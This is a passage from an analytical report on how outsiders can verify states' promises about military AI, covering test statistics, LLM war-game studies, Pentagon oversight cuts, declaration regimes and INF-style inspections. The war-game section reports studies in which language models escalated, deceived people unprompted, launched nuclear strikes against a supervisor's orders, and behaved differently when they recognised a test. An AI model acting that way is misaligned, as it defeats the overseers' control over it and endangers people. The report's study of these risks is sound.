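Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The equation then reduces to *np* = 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula).

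| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures to expect in 10,000 uses if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the failure rate were higher than the bound, a clean run of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of lying below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower.

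One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. An army that has one failure in 3,000 trials and wants to support the same 1-in-1,000 claim must therefore extend the test to about 4,700 trials without another failure. This gives it an incentive to remove the failure from the record, for instance by blaming a dirty lens. Even if the lens was dirty, the same thing could happen in war, so an outsider needs to know which trials the testers excluded and why.

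The outsider also needs to know how many test runs the army did. A classifier that fails on average once in 100 trials has about a one in twenty chance of completing a run of 300 trials without a failure. If the army does 20 such runs, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one without a failure, and it could publish only that run without reporting a false number.

Time and expense limit how far the rule can be applied to weapons. A computer can classify 3,000 stored photographs in minutes, but 3,000 live stop drills at ten a day take 300 days, and no army will fire 3,000 missiles to test their guidance. The quickest and cheapest trials are also the least like war, so strong statistical evidence tends to be about a component, such as the classifier running on stored pictures, although the state's promise is about the whole weapon.

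### Similar trials, unfamiliar ground and an enemy

The derivation multiplies the same probability *n* times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 photographs come from 30 flights of 100 frames each. Neighbouring frames show the same lorry in the same light, so a classifier that gets one right will probably get the next one right. Survey statisticians account for this by calculating an effective number of trials, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of frames per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between frames from the same flight. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. If frames from the same flight always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound is about 10 per cent.

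No one can estimate this correlation from a record without failures, because every outcome is the same. The safe course for an outsider is to count flights.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon that was trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe, and say it may do badly in the tropics or East Asia. They add that engineers can make this worse by repeatedly tuning the system until it does well where they test it. AI systems are often brittle, and their performance can drop sharply after changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

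If the army has never tested the classifier over desert, the trials alone can't rule out a failure rate of 100 per cent there. Suppose a tenth of its wartime flights cross desert and the rest cross farmland, where it has completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials then support only the claim that its overall failure rate is below about 10 per cent. The engineers may have good reasons to expect better, but an outsider would have to judge those reasons separately from the trials.

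A bound from testing also may not hold when an enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose a pattern painted on a launcher's roof makes the classifier label it a bus. The army ran its 3,000 trials honestly with unpainted launchers, and the bound was correct for those. Once the enemy finds the pattern and paints it on every launcher, the classifier may miss nearly all of them. The REAIM signatories list adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs among the risks that states should consider.

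To test how a system would hold up against an enemy, its owner usually has a group called a red team attack it and search for weaknesses. The army can then report, for example, that six specialists with full access to the model found no way to fool it in eight weeks. This is useful evidence, but no formula converts it into a failure rate, and a rival with sixty specialists and two years might find one.

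### Four ways to share a test

How much a test convinces an outsider depends on who chose the scenarios, who watched and who kept the record. The table compares four arrangements for testing the same classifier.

| Arrangement | What the outsider learns | What stays open | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | The claimed result, which later evidence may contradict | Whether the tests took place and how many runs are missing | Few |
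| Audited test record | Which version the developer tested, in what conditions, with which failures and exclusions | Whether the scenarios were hard enough or resembled the battlefield | Failure cases; test conditions, which hint at planned missions |
| Joint test on agreed scenarios | How the system performs in front of the outsider | Whether the developer tuned it for these scenarios | Actual performance; what each side considers worth testing |
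| Test on scenarios the developer has not seen | How the system copes with situations its developer did not prepare for | Situations that the outsider did not think of or chose to hold back | Weaknesses that even the developer may not know; the outsider's own knowledge |

Only the first arrangement is ordinary practice between states. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast existing AI commitments, in which developers verify themselves, with the checks by several parties that they think military systems need. A summary can still be useful if it is specific. If an army states a false-flag rate for daylight over farmland, journalists and investigators can compare that figure with what happens there.

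An audit can solve the problem of the 20 runs, but only if the testers register each run before it starts. Otherwise they can leave failed runs out of the record they give the auditor. The auditor could be a neutral body rather than a rival, and it could read the whole record but publish only whether the record supports the claim. The failures are the most sensitive part of the record, because a dozen photographs in which the classifier missed a launcher would show a rival how to hide one.

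In a joint test, both sides can agree beforehand that the scenarios are fair. But a developer who has 300 agreed scenarios for a month can keep adjusting the classifier until it passes all of them. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, which would not apply to any other scenarios. Joint tests suit functions with less to memorise, such as a drone's response to a stop command while someone jams its radio link.

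Scenarios the developer has not seen make the statistics meaningful again if both sides agree on a general description, such as farmland, daylight and certain classes of vehicle, and the outsider draws test pictures at random from a large sealed collection. A test of 300 pictures without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for pictures of that kind. The developer sees each picture during the test, so the outsider can use it only once.

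This arrangement is the most convincing of the four, but a rival state would have trouble offering it. To test whether the other side's classifier can detect launchers under its best camouflage netting, the rival would have to supply pictures of its own, which the developer could use as training data. It would probably withhold them, and so learn nothing from the classifier's success about the case that worries it most. An ally or a neutral laboratory would risk less by taking part.

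In either kind of live test, the outsider must also confirm that the system being tested is the one in service, but software, unlike warheads, gives inspectors no physical signal to measure.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also starting to use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write replies to questions, for planning and analysis. Failure is harder to define for these models than for a system that labels photographs, because a question such as how to respond to a blockade may have no agreed answer. Researchers have mostly got around this by counting how often the models recommend actions that any government would want to be rare, above all the use of nuclear weapons.

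*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Eight copies of the same model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model described the consequences after each turn. The experiment covered five models and three opening situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination, or 150 simulations in total.

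Each action had a severity score, such as −2 for a step towards peace and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 turns. In the neutral situation, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose by 156 per cent, from 10.15 to 26.02 (the paper's figure of 256 per cent is the final score as a share of the first). GPT-3.5 also ordered an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per neutral simulation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm ordered about 20.

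Neither the finished GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude 2 ordered a nuclear strike in any of its 30 simulations. How low a risk this implies depends on what counts as a trial. With eight countries each taking 14 turns per simulation, each model had 3,360 turns. If each turn were a separate trial, the rule of three would put the chance of a nuclear strike below 0.1 per cent per turn. But turns in the same simulation affect one another, so they aren't independent. If each simulation is a trial instead, the bound is 10 per cent per simulation, which is too high to be reassuring. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

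*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 later models in 14,400 simulations. Models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and stronger reasoning often increased the risk. Fujimoto and Benz note in their summary of the work that some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. An outsider can use such results more easily than GPT-4's clean record, because one well-documented strike refutes a claim that a given version never disobeys.

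The models used in both experiments have since been superseded. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each of the 329 turns, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions.

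GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline (17 per cent) and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. The samples are small, and Payne cautions that the deadlines came with their own storylines, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a ministry that had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaves when it is about to lose.

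The same tournament shows why an outsider needs the full record. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but in both games a rule that simulates accidents had replaced its choice with a more extreme one. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Both choices were drastic, but an outsider who read only a one-line summary would have thought the model chose all-out war.

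In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising and in some cases added sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models, five times each, which produced about 380,000 responses. Because responses to the same scenario are correlated, they used the scenario rather than the individual response as the unit of analysis.

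On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option, meaning a threat or an attack, in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of responses on average) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate.

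An outsider can measure this kind of consistency without deciding which answers are right, but it is a poor measure of reliability. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses.

Some of the team work for Scale AI, which, according to Rivera and colleagues, builds military decision systems for the US government. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how people see such models. But the team published its scenarios, prompts and responses, so anyone who doubts the counts can redo them. Military developers rarely give outsiders this much information.

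Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a passed test is weak evidence about real use unless the model could not tell the two apart. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That seems right about predicting a model's behaviour. A government can show that a particular version did not recommend a nuclear strike in particular scenarios, and an outsider can confirm this by repeating the test. There is no comparable test for the broader promise that the model will not recommend one in a real crisis.

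### The Pentagon's test office

Measure F leaves audits to a state's own defence personnel, so how much outsiders learn depends on how many testers the state employs and what it lets them publish. The American case is the best documented because Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits the Pentagon and usually publishes its findings. Nothing comparable seems to be public about testing in China or Russia.

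The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work. The military services run their own tests, while this office sets policy and oversees the major programmes. For years it also published an annual report on those programmes' results, which gave outsiders something between a developer's summary and an audited record.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). In a memo, Hegseth gave the office seven days to end its contractor support and described the functions he was removing as redundant or not required by law. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

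The GAO examined the consequences in a report of 30 June 2026, which Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises. By its count, authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under the office's oversight dropped from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so not all of the drop is lost scrutiny. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a pathway meant to field new equipment quickly.

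Staff told the GAO that they now cover more weapons, often outside their own field, and that the office lacks expertise in electronic warfare. It would need that expertise to judge whether an off switch still works under jamming. The GAO identified a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm any case of this.

In August 2026 the Pentagon also stopped making its weapons testing reports public, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an article from Responsible Statecraft, adds that the department took down 25 years of annual reports and moved them to a restricted network. The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into a map of American weaknesses.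 Critics replied that it had removed only the pages leading to the reports and that some direct links still worked.

The Pentagon's worry is reasonable for recent reports, since a published failure helps an enemy who is looking for one. It is much less convincing for a weapon that left service ten years ago. The department could also have kept publishing which systems and versions it had tested, and how many trials each went through, while withholding descriptions of failures. The reports would then have kept some of their value for anyone checking a promise under measure I.

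The office responsible for the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy has also been understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts for that work in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which draws on a GAO report of 14 October. A council meant to share methods between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. By late November the organisation had a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and a redesigned website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about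 it, as it had done under the old name.

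## Declarations: what is reported and how it can be cross-checked

A declaration is a party's statement of what it has, does or has tested, which others can compare with other evidence. The annual test reports that the Pentagon withdrew from public view were declarations. Even a false declaration can be useful, because later evidence can contradict it. Suppose a government declares that an operator approves every target its drones attack, and investigators then recover the wreck of one of those drones and find that it had no radio receiver. Either the government lied or it did not know what its forces were flying. Without the declaration, the wreck would show only how one drone worked.

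A false declaration also takes continued effort to maintain. Ministers' answers in parliament, training manuals and export brochures all have to agree with it for years, and an engineer who knows it is false can dispute a specific claim. This only works if the wording is definite, since no accident would clearly contradict a statement as vague as "we use AI responsibly". If nobody contradicts a declaration, that may be because nobody was able to check it.

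### Policy, procedure, inventory and test results

A declaration of policy states the rules that a government sets for itself. Examples include the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the principles it adopted in early 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss these principles in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. Other governments set out their positions in contributions to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, which REAIM's signatories specifically mentioned. A declaration of policy is hard to disprove, because a single strike that breaks the rules may only show that an officer disobeyed them.

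A declaration of procedure describes how a government applies its rules, such as who conducts legal reviews of new weapons and at what stage. According to CNAS, the United States encourages other countries to review weapons strictly but does not share its own reviews of specific weapons. Outsiders can therefore learn that the procedure exists but not whether a given drone went through it.

An inventory of the systems a state has is much easier to disprove than a policy, because a single sighting of an unlisted system contradicts it. For AI, the inventory would have to list functions as well as aircraft, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets without changing how it looks. The Pentagon has not disclosed which autonomous weapons it has reviewed, which suggests that it is far from publishing such an inventory.

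Declarations of test results, such as the withdrawn Pentagon reports, cover how well a system performed and under what conditions. If the United States is typical, governments publish policy freely, describe procedure in outline, and withhold inventories and test results.

### What diplomats and researchers have proposed

In paragraph 23 of the Pathways to Action, REAIM's signatories recommended confidence-building measures in February 2026, meaning steps that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. States would share information, partly through military academies, about their policies, oversight, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. They would also hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, and consider visits to facilities or centres of excellence and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

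The signatories offer to share their review methods but not the reviews. A stated method can still be specific enough for other evidence to contradict it. If a state says that its lawyers review a weapon again after every software update, a leaked schedule showing monthly updates and yearly reviews would disprove the claim. Visits give the host more control because it chooses which building to show, and visitors to a centre of excellence may see little more than lecture rooms.

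An advantage of crisis communication is that the other side can quickly check what it is told. For example, a duty officer might call to say that a drone has lost its link and will circle for 40 minutes before it lands in the sea. The other side can watch the drone and know within the hour whether the statement was true.

Horowitz and Scharre had offered a longer list five years earlier, as ideas for discussion rather than recommendations. They suggested that states describe how they test military AI without revealing what it can do. They also noted that a rival who learns to test better may build better weapons. Each government would have to decide whether it is safer if an enemy's AI is reliable or prone to accidents.

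The most practical idea from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by warships. States would agree how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet, such as firing only if fired upon. Outsiders can check whether states follow such rules by watching what a drone does, without seeing its software. A government could also announce its own rule without an agreement. The record of similar agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed two on military encounters, in 1998 and 2014, and CNAS notes that air and naval incidents between them continued.

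The same paper covers markings, such as lights or radio signals that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas closed to autonomous systems. Markings would be believable only if states had little to gain from false ones. An army could easily put a false marking on a drone to make its enemy hesitate. A closed area is easier to check if outsiders can tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one.

Some of these ideas resemble what governments did later, although this does not show that the paper influenced them. Horowitz and Scharre discussed a non-binding code of conduct, which roughly describes the 2023 Political Declaration. They also proposed that nuclear powers keep launch decisions under human control, as Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. The United States has since become less open about testing. The Pathways' closest provision on incidents between autonomous systems is an invitation to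 consider crisis communication. More proposals may follow. A UN advisory board is looking for new confidence-building tools, including some for emerging technologies, according to the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*.

### A specimen declaration for one drone

None of these proposals includes a form for a state to fill in. The invented example below covers one type of armed drone that uses the launcher-finding classifier from the discussion of test statistics.

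| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Finds mobile missile launchers in camera images and, once an operator approves, crashes into the one selected |
| Permitted use | Launchers on open farmland, in daylight, at least 2 km from any town |
| Point of human decision | An operator sees the live image and approves each target no more than 60 seconds before impact; a drone that loses its radio link before approval flies home |
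| Test conditions | 3,000 separate flights past civilian vehicles, in daylight over farmland, at 500 to 2,000 metres; no vehicle wrongly flagged |
| Version | Classifier 4.2, with the cryptographic hash of its weights file |
| Date of review | Legal and technical review completed on 14 March 2026 |

Film of the drone diving at a radar truck would count against the entry for function. One film could show a classifier mistake, but a dozen would suggest that the army uses the drone against radars too. An enemy can learn from the entry which vehicles to disguise, though one that has lost launchers to these drones will already know.

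Permitted use is the easiest entry to check, because a strike happens at a place and a time. Residents photograph the damage, and analysts match the buildings to satellite images and estimate the hour from the shadows. But the enemy can also learn from the entry that this drone will not attack launchers within two kilometres of a town, which gives it a reason to park them there, among civilians. The government could leave the distance out, but then a strike at the edge of a town would no longer contradict the declaration.

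The enemy may have the best evidence for checking the declared point of human decision. Suppose its jammer blocked the drone's control frequencies from 14:02 to 14:20 and the drone struck at 14:11. No approval could have reached the drone in the nine minutes before impact, so the strike would have breached the declaration's limit of 60 seconds between approval and impact. Without that limit, the government could reply that the operator had approved the target at 14:01. The evidence isn't conclusive, since jamming is often incomplete and the enemy has an interest in claiming that it worked.

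This entry also gives away the most military advantage. It reveals to the enemy that a drone returns home when it loses its link, so a good enough jammer is a complete defence. The Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked after losing contact in 2026 show why a government at war might break such a promise or refuse to make it.

The test entry is nearly impossible for outsiders to contradict, because only the army knows how many civilian vehicles its drones have passed over. The 3,000 clean flights support a rate below one wrong flag per 1,000 civilian vehicles. Suppose journalists later find 20 lorries that the drones destroyed by mistake. If the drones had passed over 5,000 civilian vehicles, that rate would lead to fewer than five wrong flags on average, and the 20 lorries would refute it. If they had passed over 50,000, up to 50 wrong flags would fit the claim. A useful declaration would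 therefore have to include how much the army uses the drone. Even without that figure, the entry helps an enemy, who will read it and move launchers at night and through forests, where the classifier has no test record.

An enemy who captures a drone with readable memory could check whether the hash of its software matches the declared hash. The declared hash reveals nothing about the software's contents, but a series of declarations would show how often the state updates it.

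Reporting the date of a review reveals almost nothing sensitive, and the date is useful for cross-checking when the declaration also gives the version reviewed. If a declaration lists a March review of version 4.2 but, according to a contractor's press release, engineers finished that version in May, the review cannot have covered it. Outsiders can look for such mismatches without visiting a site, using parliamentary answers, audit reports and what companies publish about their own products.

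### Returns on biology and notices of missile launches

Two older systems suggest how many governments would fill in such a form and how many would read the results. The first belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year. The returns now cover research laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

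*Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) counts 106 returns from parties in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. About 60 per cent of the membership filed in 2024, nearly four decades after the system began. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed for the year. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025) records the head of the support unit as saying that only 63 parties had filed every year since 2020 and that 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

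He also told the delegates that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He is right if a declaration means a formal account that inspectors then check, as it often does in arms control. The returns are still declarations in the broader sense of statements that people can compare with other evidence. But the parties did not design them for judging compliance, and CBW Events reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail for it.

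Few people seem to make the comparison anyway. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 officials responsible for the Convention in their own countries. Seven per cent said they regularly read other countries' returns, while 59 per cent said they hardly or never did. The sample was not representative, but these are the people one would most expect to read the returns. Outside experts could make only some of the comparisons, because governments had made 65 per cent of the 2025 returns available only to other parties to the Convention. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, list a shortage of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

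Some inaccuracies are probably honest mistakes. In the same poll, 49 per cent of the officials said they needed guidance or substantial help to prepare a return, and the support unit has noticed that countries interpret some questions differently. If a return omits a laboratory, the government may be hiding it, or a new official may have misread the form. Similarly, a drone declaration that gave last year's software version could be either deceptive or mistaken.

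Filling in the form can help the declaring government, because ministries that rarely talk to each other have to pool what they know. CBW Events points out that this checks whether the government is aware of everything under its control. If a defence ministry cannot find out which classifier its drones run, it has discovered a serious problem, even if no other country ever reads the declaration.

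Deciding how much to ask for is harder, because simpler forms attract more returns but collect less information. Japan has promoted a compromise in which a country starts with the parts it can answer and adds the rest in later years. A state could begin a drone declaration the same way, giving the version and date of review first and adding the point of human decision once it trusted its neighbours more.

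The parties have also found the forms very hard to change, and last made major revisions in 1991. They discussed improvements in February 2026 but reached no conclusion, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August they were still arguing over how to handle proposals for changes, with Russia pressing for consideration of its own on overseas military laboratories (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). A form for military AI that stayed the same for 35 years would soon cover systems that were no longer in use.

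The other system, the Hague Code of Conduct, is closer to the promises on military AI because it is not a treaty. Subscribing states may keep their ballistic missiles but promise to file a yearly declaration about them and to give notice before each missile test or space launch. The Code had 93 subscribers when it began in 2002 and 143 by November 2022, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022), a brief from an EU-funded project that promotes the Code. China, Pakistan and Iran, which all have active missile programmes, had not joined.

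In 2004 the subscribers introduced a simplified form for the yearly declaration. The filing rate rose from about a third in 2005 to more than two thirds a few years later, especially because more states without ballistic missiles filed. A higher filing rate can therefore come largely from states with nothing to declare. Their declarations still have some value, because a missile discovered later would show them to be false. Maitre and Meyzonnade describe compliance among states that do have missiles or space launchers as fully satisfactory, but give no percentage. They also list only four visits to launch sites in about twenty years, in Norway (2004), Japan (2005) and French Guiana (2011 and 2022).

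Launch notices have become general practice among the Code's subscribers, and they are unusually easy to check. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a large rocket within moments, so a state that skips a notice can expect others to find out. Other states can also judge whether a notice was adequate. After what appears to have been a Chinese test, the US State Department complained that the notice had come only hours before the launch and had too little detail, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. China was under no obligation to the Code's subscribers, but their practice gave the United States a basis for its complaint.

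Unlike a rocket launch, installing a new classifier gives off no signal that outsiders can detect, so a declaration about military AI is harder to check than a launch notice and more like a return under the Biological Weapons Convention. The exceptions are entries about where, when and how a weapon attacks, because attacks leave traces that outsiders can find.

### Do declarations reward liars?

A government that fills in the specimen honestly shows its enemies that they can counter the drone by jamming it, moving at night and parking near towns. Another government could copy the same reassuring entries, keep its real settings secret and still gain its neighbours' trust. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar problem with codes of conduct, where a country that holds back because it believes others are doing the same is exposed if they cheat. They think this may matter most for democracies,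 whose bureaucracies tend to make them keep agreements.

A register for military AI could make openness reciprocal by showing each field only to governments that had completed that field themselves. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Hague Code fully does this. Every party to the Convention can read the restricted returns, including the 35 that had never filed one, and subscribers to the Hague Code gain access to each other's information by joining. Reciprocal access would stop free riders, but a government could still gain access by filing a false entry.

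Outsiders need to cross-check a declaration to catch a lie, and more entries give them more chances. If all six entries in the specimen are false and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 per cent. That would be enough to deter a government that would lose four times as much if exposed as it would gain if not, but just short of enough if the loss only equalled the gain. However, a careful liar would falsify only the entry on the point of human decision, which lowers the chance of exposure to 10 per cent.

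The reply is therefore strongest for entries on which outsiders collect their own evidence and weak for test results. It also depends on someone reading the declarations, which can't be taken for granted, as the biological returns show. Readers also need a way to question the government concerned, such as the one European states attached to their exchanges of military data in the Vienna Document. For a few promises, cheating by the other side matters less. CNAS makes this point about human control of nuclear launches, since a state that wants a person in charge for its own safety loses little if a rival lies about doing the same.

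In the February 2026 talks on biological weapons, some diplomats again argued that every effective verification system is binding. According to CBW Events, the usual answer is that a system needs a legally binding core but that voluntary measures can reinforce it. The promises on military AI have no such core for declarations to reinforce, and even a binding CCW instrument would supply one only for autonomous weapons.

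## Inspection: examining a system without exposing its secrets

A government that doubts another's declaration may want an inspection, which is an examination of a site, system, record or model by people from outside the inspected organisation. The main difficulty is that inspectors from a rival state may learn much more than whether the host keeps its promise. American and Soviet negotiators worked on this problem for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Unlike the promises on military AI, the treaty was binding and gave each side a right to inspect.

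### Telling one missile from another

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, a single-warhead intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s at a factory in the closed city of Votkinsk and continued to assemble SS-25s there. The missiles left by rail in sealed canisters, and the Americans feared that an SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20.

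Fujimoto and Benz overstate the likeness between the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles when they call them externally identical. Soviet negotiators described them as "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history. The first stages and the canisters were much alike, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Inspectors could measure a difference in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

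From July 1988 up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory. They could patrol its perimeter and check what came out at any hour, but they could not go inside. Eight times a year they could open a canister chosen at random. Suppose the factory shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure). If one of them had been a hidden SS-20, the inspectors would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten had been, the chance of finding at least one would have been 67 per cent. Random openings are more likely to catch large violations, which matter most under Nitze's standard, than small ones.

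In January 1990 the Americans finished installing CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage through the wall of a railcar. Soviet officials objected that the machine did not match the agreed description. They wanted to be sure that it photographed no more of the missile than it needed to measure it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar, and the Americans watched it for eight days. When the Soviets said they were taking it away, the American commander invoked the treaty's inspection protocol and had the canister inside opened. Two more railcars left the same day without a scan, and the US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

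Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory and settled on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine take the agreed measurements. The machine was in use by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is an early case of managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors answer an agreed question while unrelated secrets stay hidden.

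Inspectors measured neutrons at former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for SS-25s. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and the three warheads on an SS-20 produce a different pattern from the single warhead on an SS-25. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each kind while Soviet escorts confirmed the figures. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister from outside and cleared the missile if the reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Inspectors could also choose one canister to be opened whatever the readings showed.

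These two instruments were exceptions. Most INF inspectors relied on their eyes and a few simple measurements of length, diameter and weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*. The monitoring at Votkinsk ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the neutron detector, says that inspectors later used it under two treaties on long-range weapons, START and New START.

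Fujimoto and Benz cite the neutron measurements as an example of the kind of test that AI lacks. Trained experts can repeat a physical measurement and compare it with an objective standard, but they cannot measure a model's future decisions this way. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside trained models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

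This is true, but it requires more of AI inspectors than the treaty required of missile inspectors. A neutron reading helped to establish which missile was in the canister, and the negotiators had written the treaty so that this was what mattered. Inspectors did not have to predict whether Soviet commanders would ever fire an SS-25. Inspectors of military AI would need an equally narrow question to answer.

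### Tracing the fire command

Mittelsteadt proposes asking whether AI can command a given function. If the commitment is that a person approves every use of force, that function is releasing the weapon.

Many experts had assumed that inspectors would have to read all the software in a drone, because any part they skipped might contain a program that controls the weapon. Few armed forces would allow this, and no inspector could decipher a trained model anyway. Mittelsteadt points out that a drone consists of subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and weapon release, each with its own software. States could agree in advance to divide them into two kinds of zone:

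- A verification zone is open. It contains the function that AI must not command, and inspectors can examine its code and wiring to see where its instructions come from.
- A quarantine zone stays closed. It contains the secret parts, usually including the operating system that coordinates the rest. Inspectors assume that AI is present there, even if it isn't.

Inspectors then trace every instruction that can reach the weapon. If any can come from a quarantine zone, they can't rule out that AI commands the weapon. If all of them come from open parts without AI, the drone passes. This method also closes the loophole in the Political Declaration's loose definition of AI, because inspectors treat a closed subsystem as AI whatever its owner calls it.

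The zones have to be separate for this to work. Engineers can leave an air gap between them, with no wire or radio link. Where the zones must exchange data, Mittelsteadt suggests a verification checkpoint, a program that checks every instruction to the open zone and rejects any from unauthorised sources. The program can be short enough for an inspector to understand. A "centaur checkpoint" also sorts instructions by what they order, so it might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block an order to fire.

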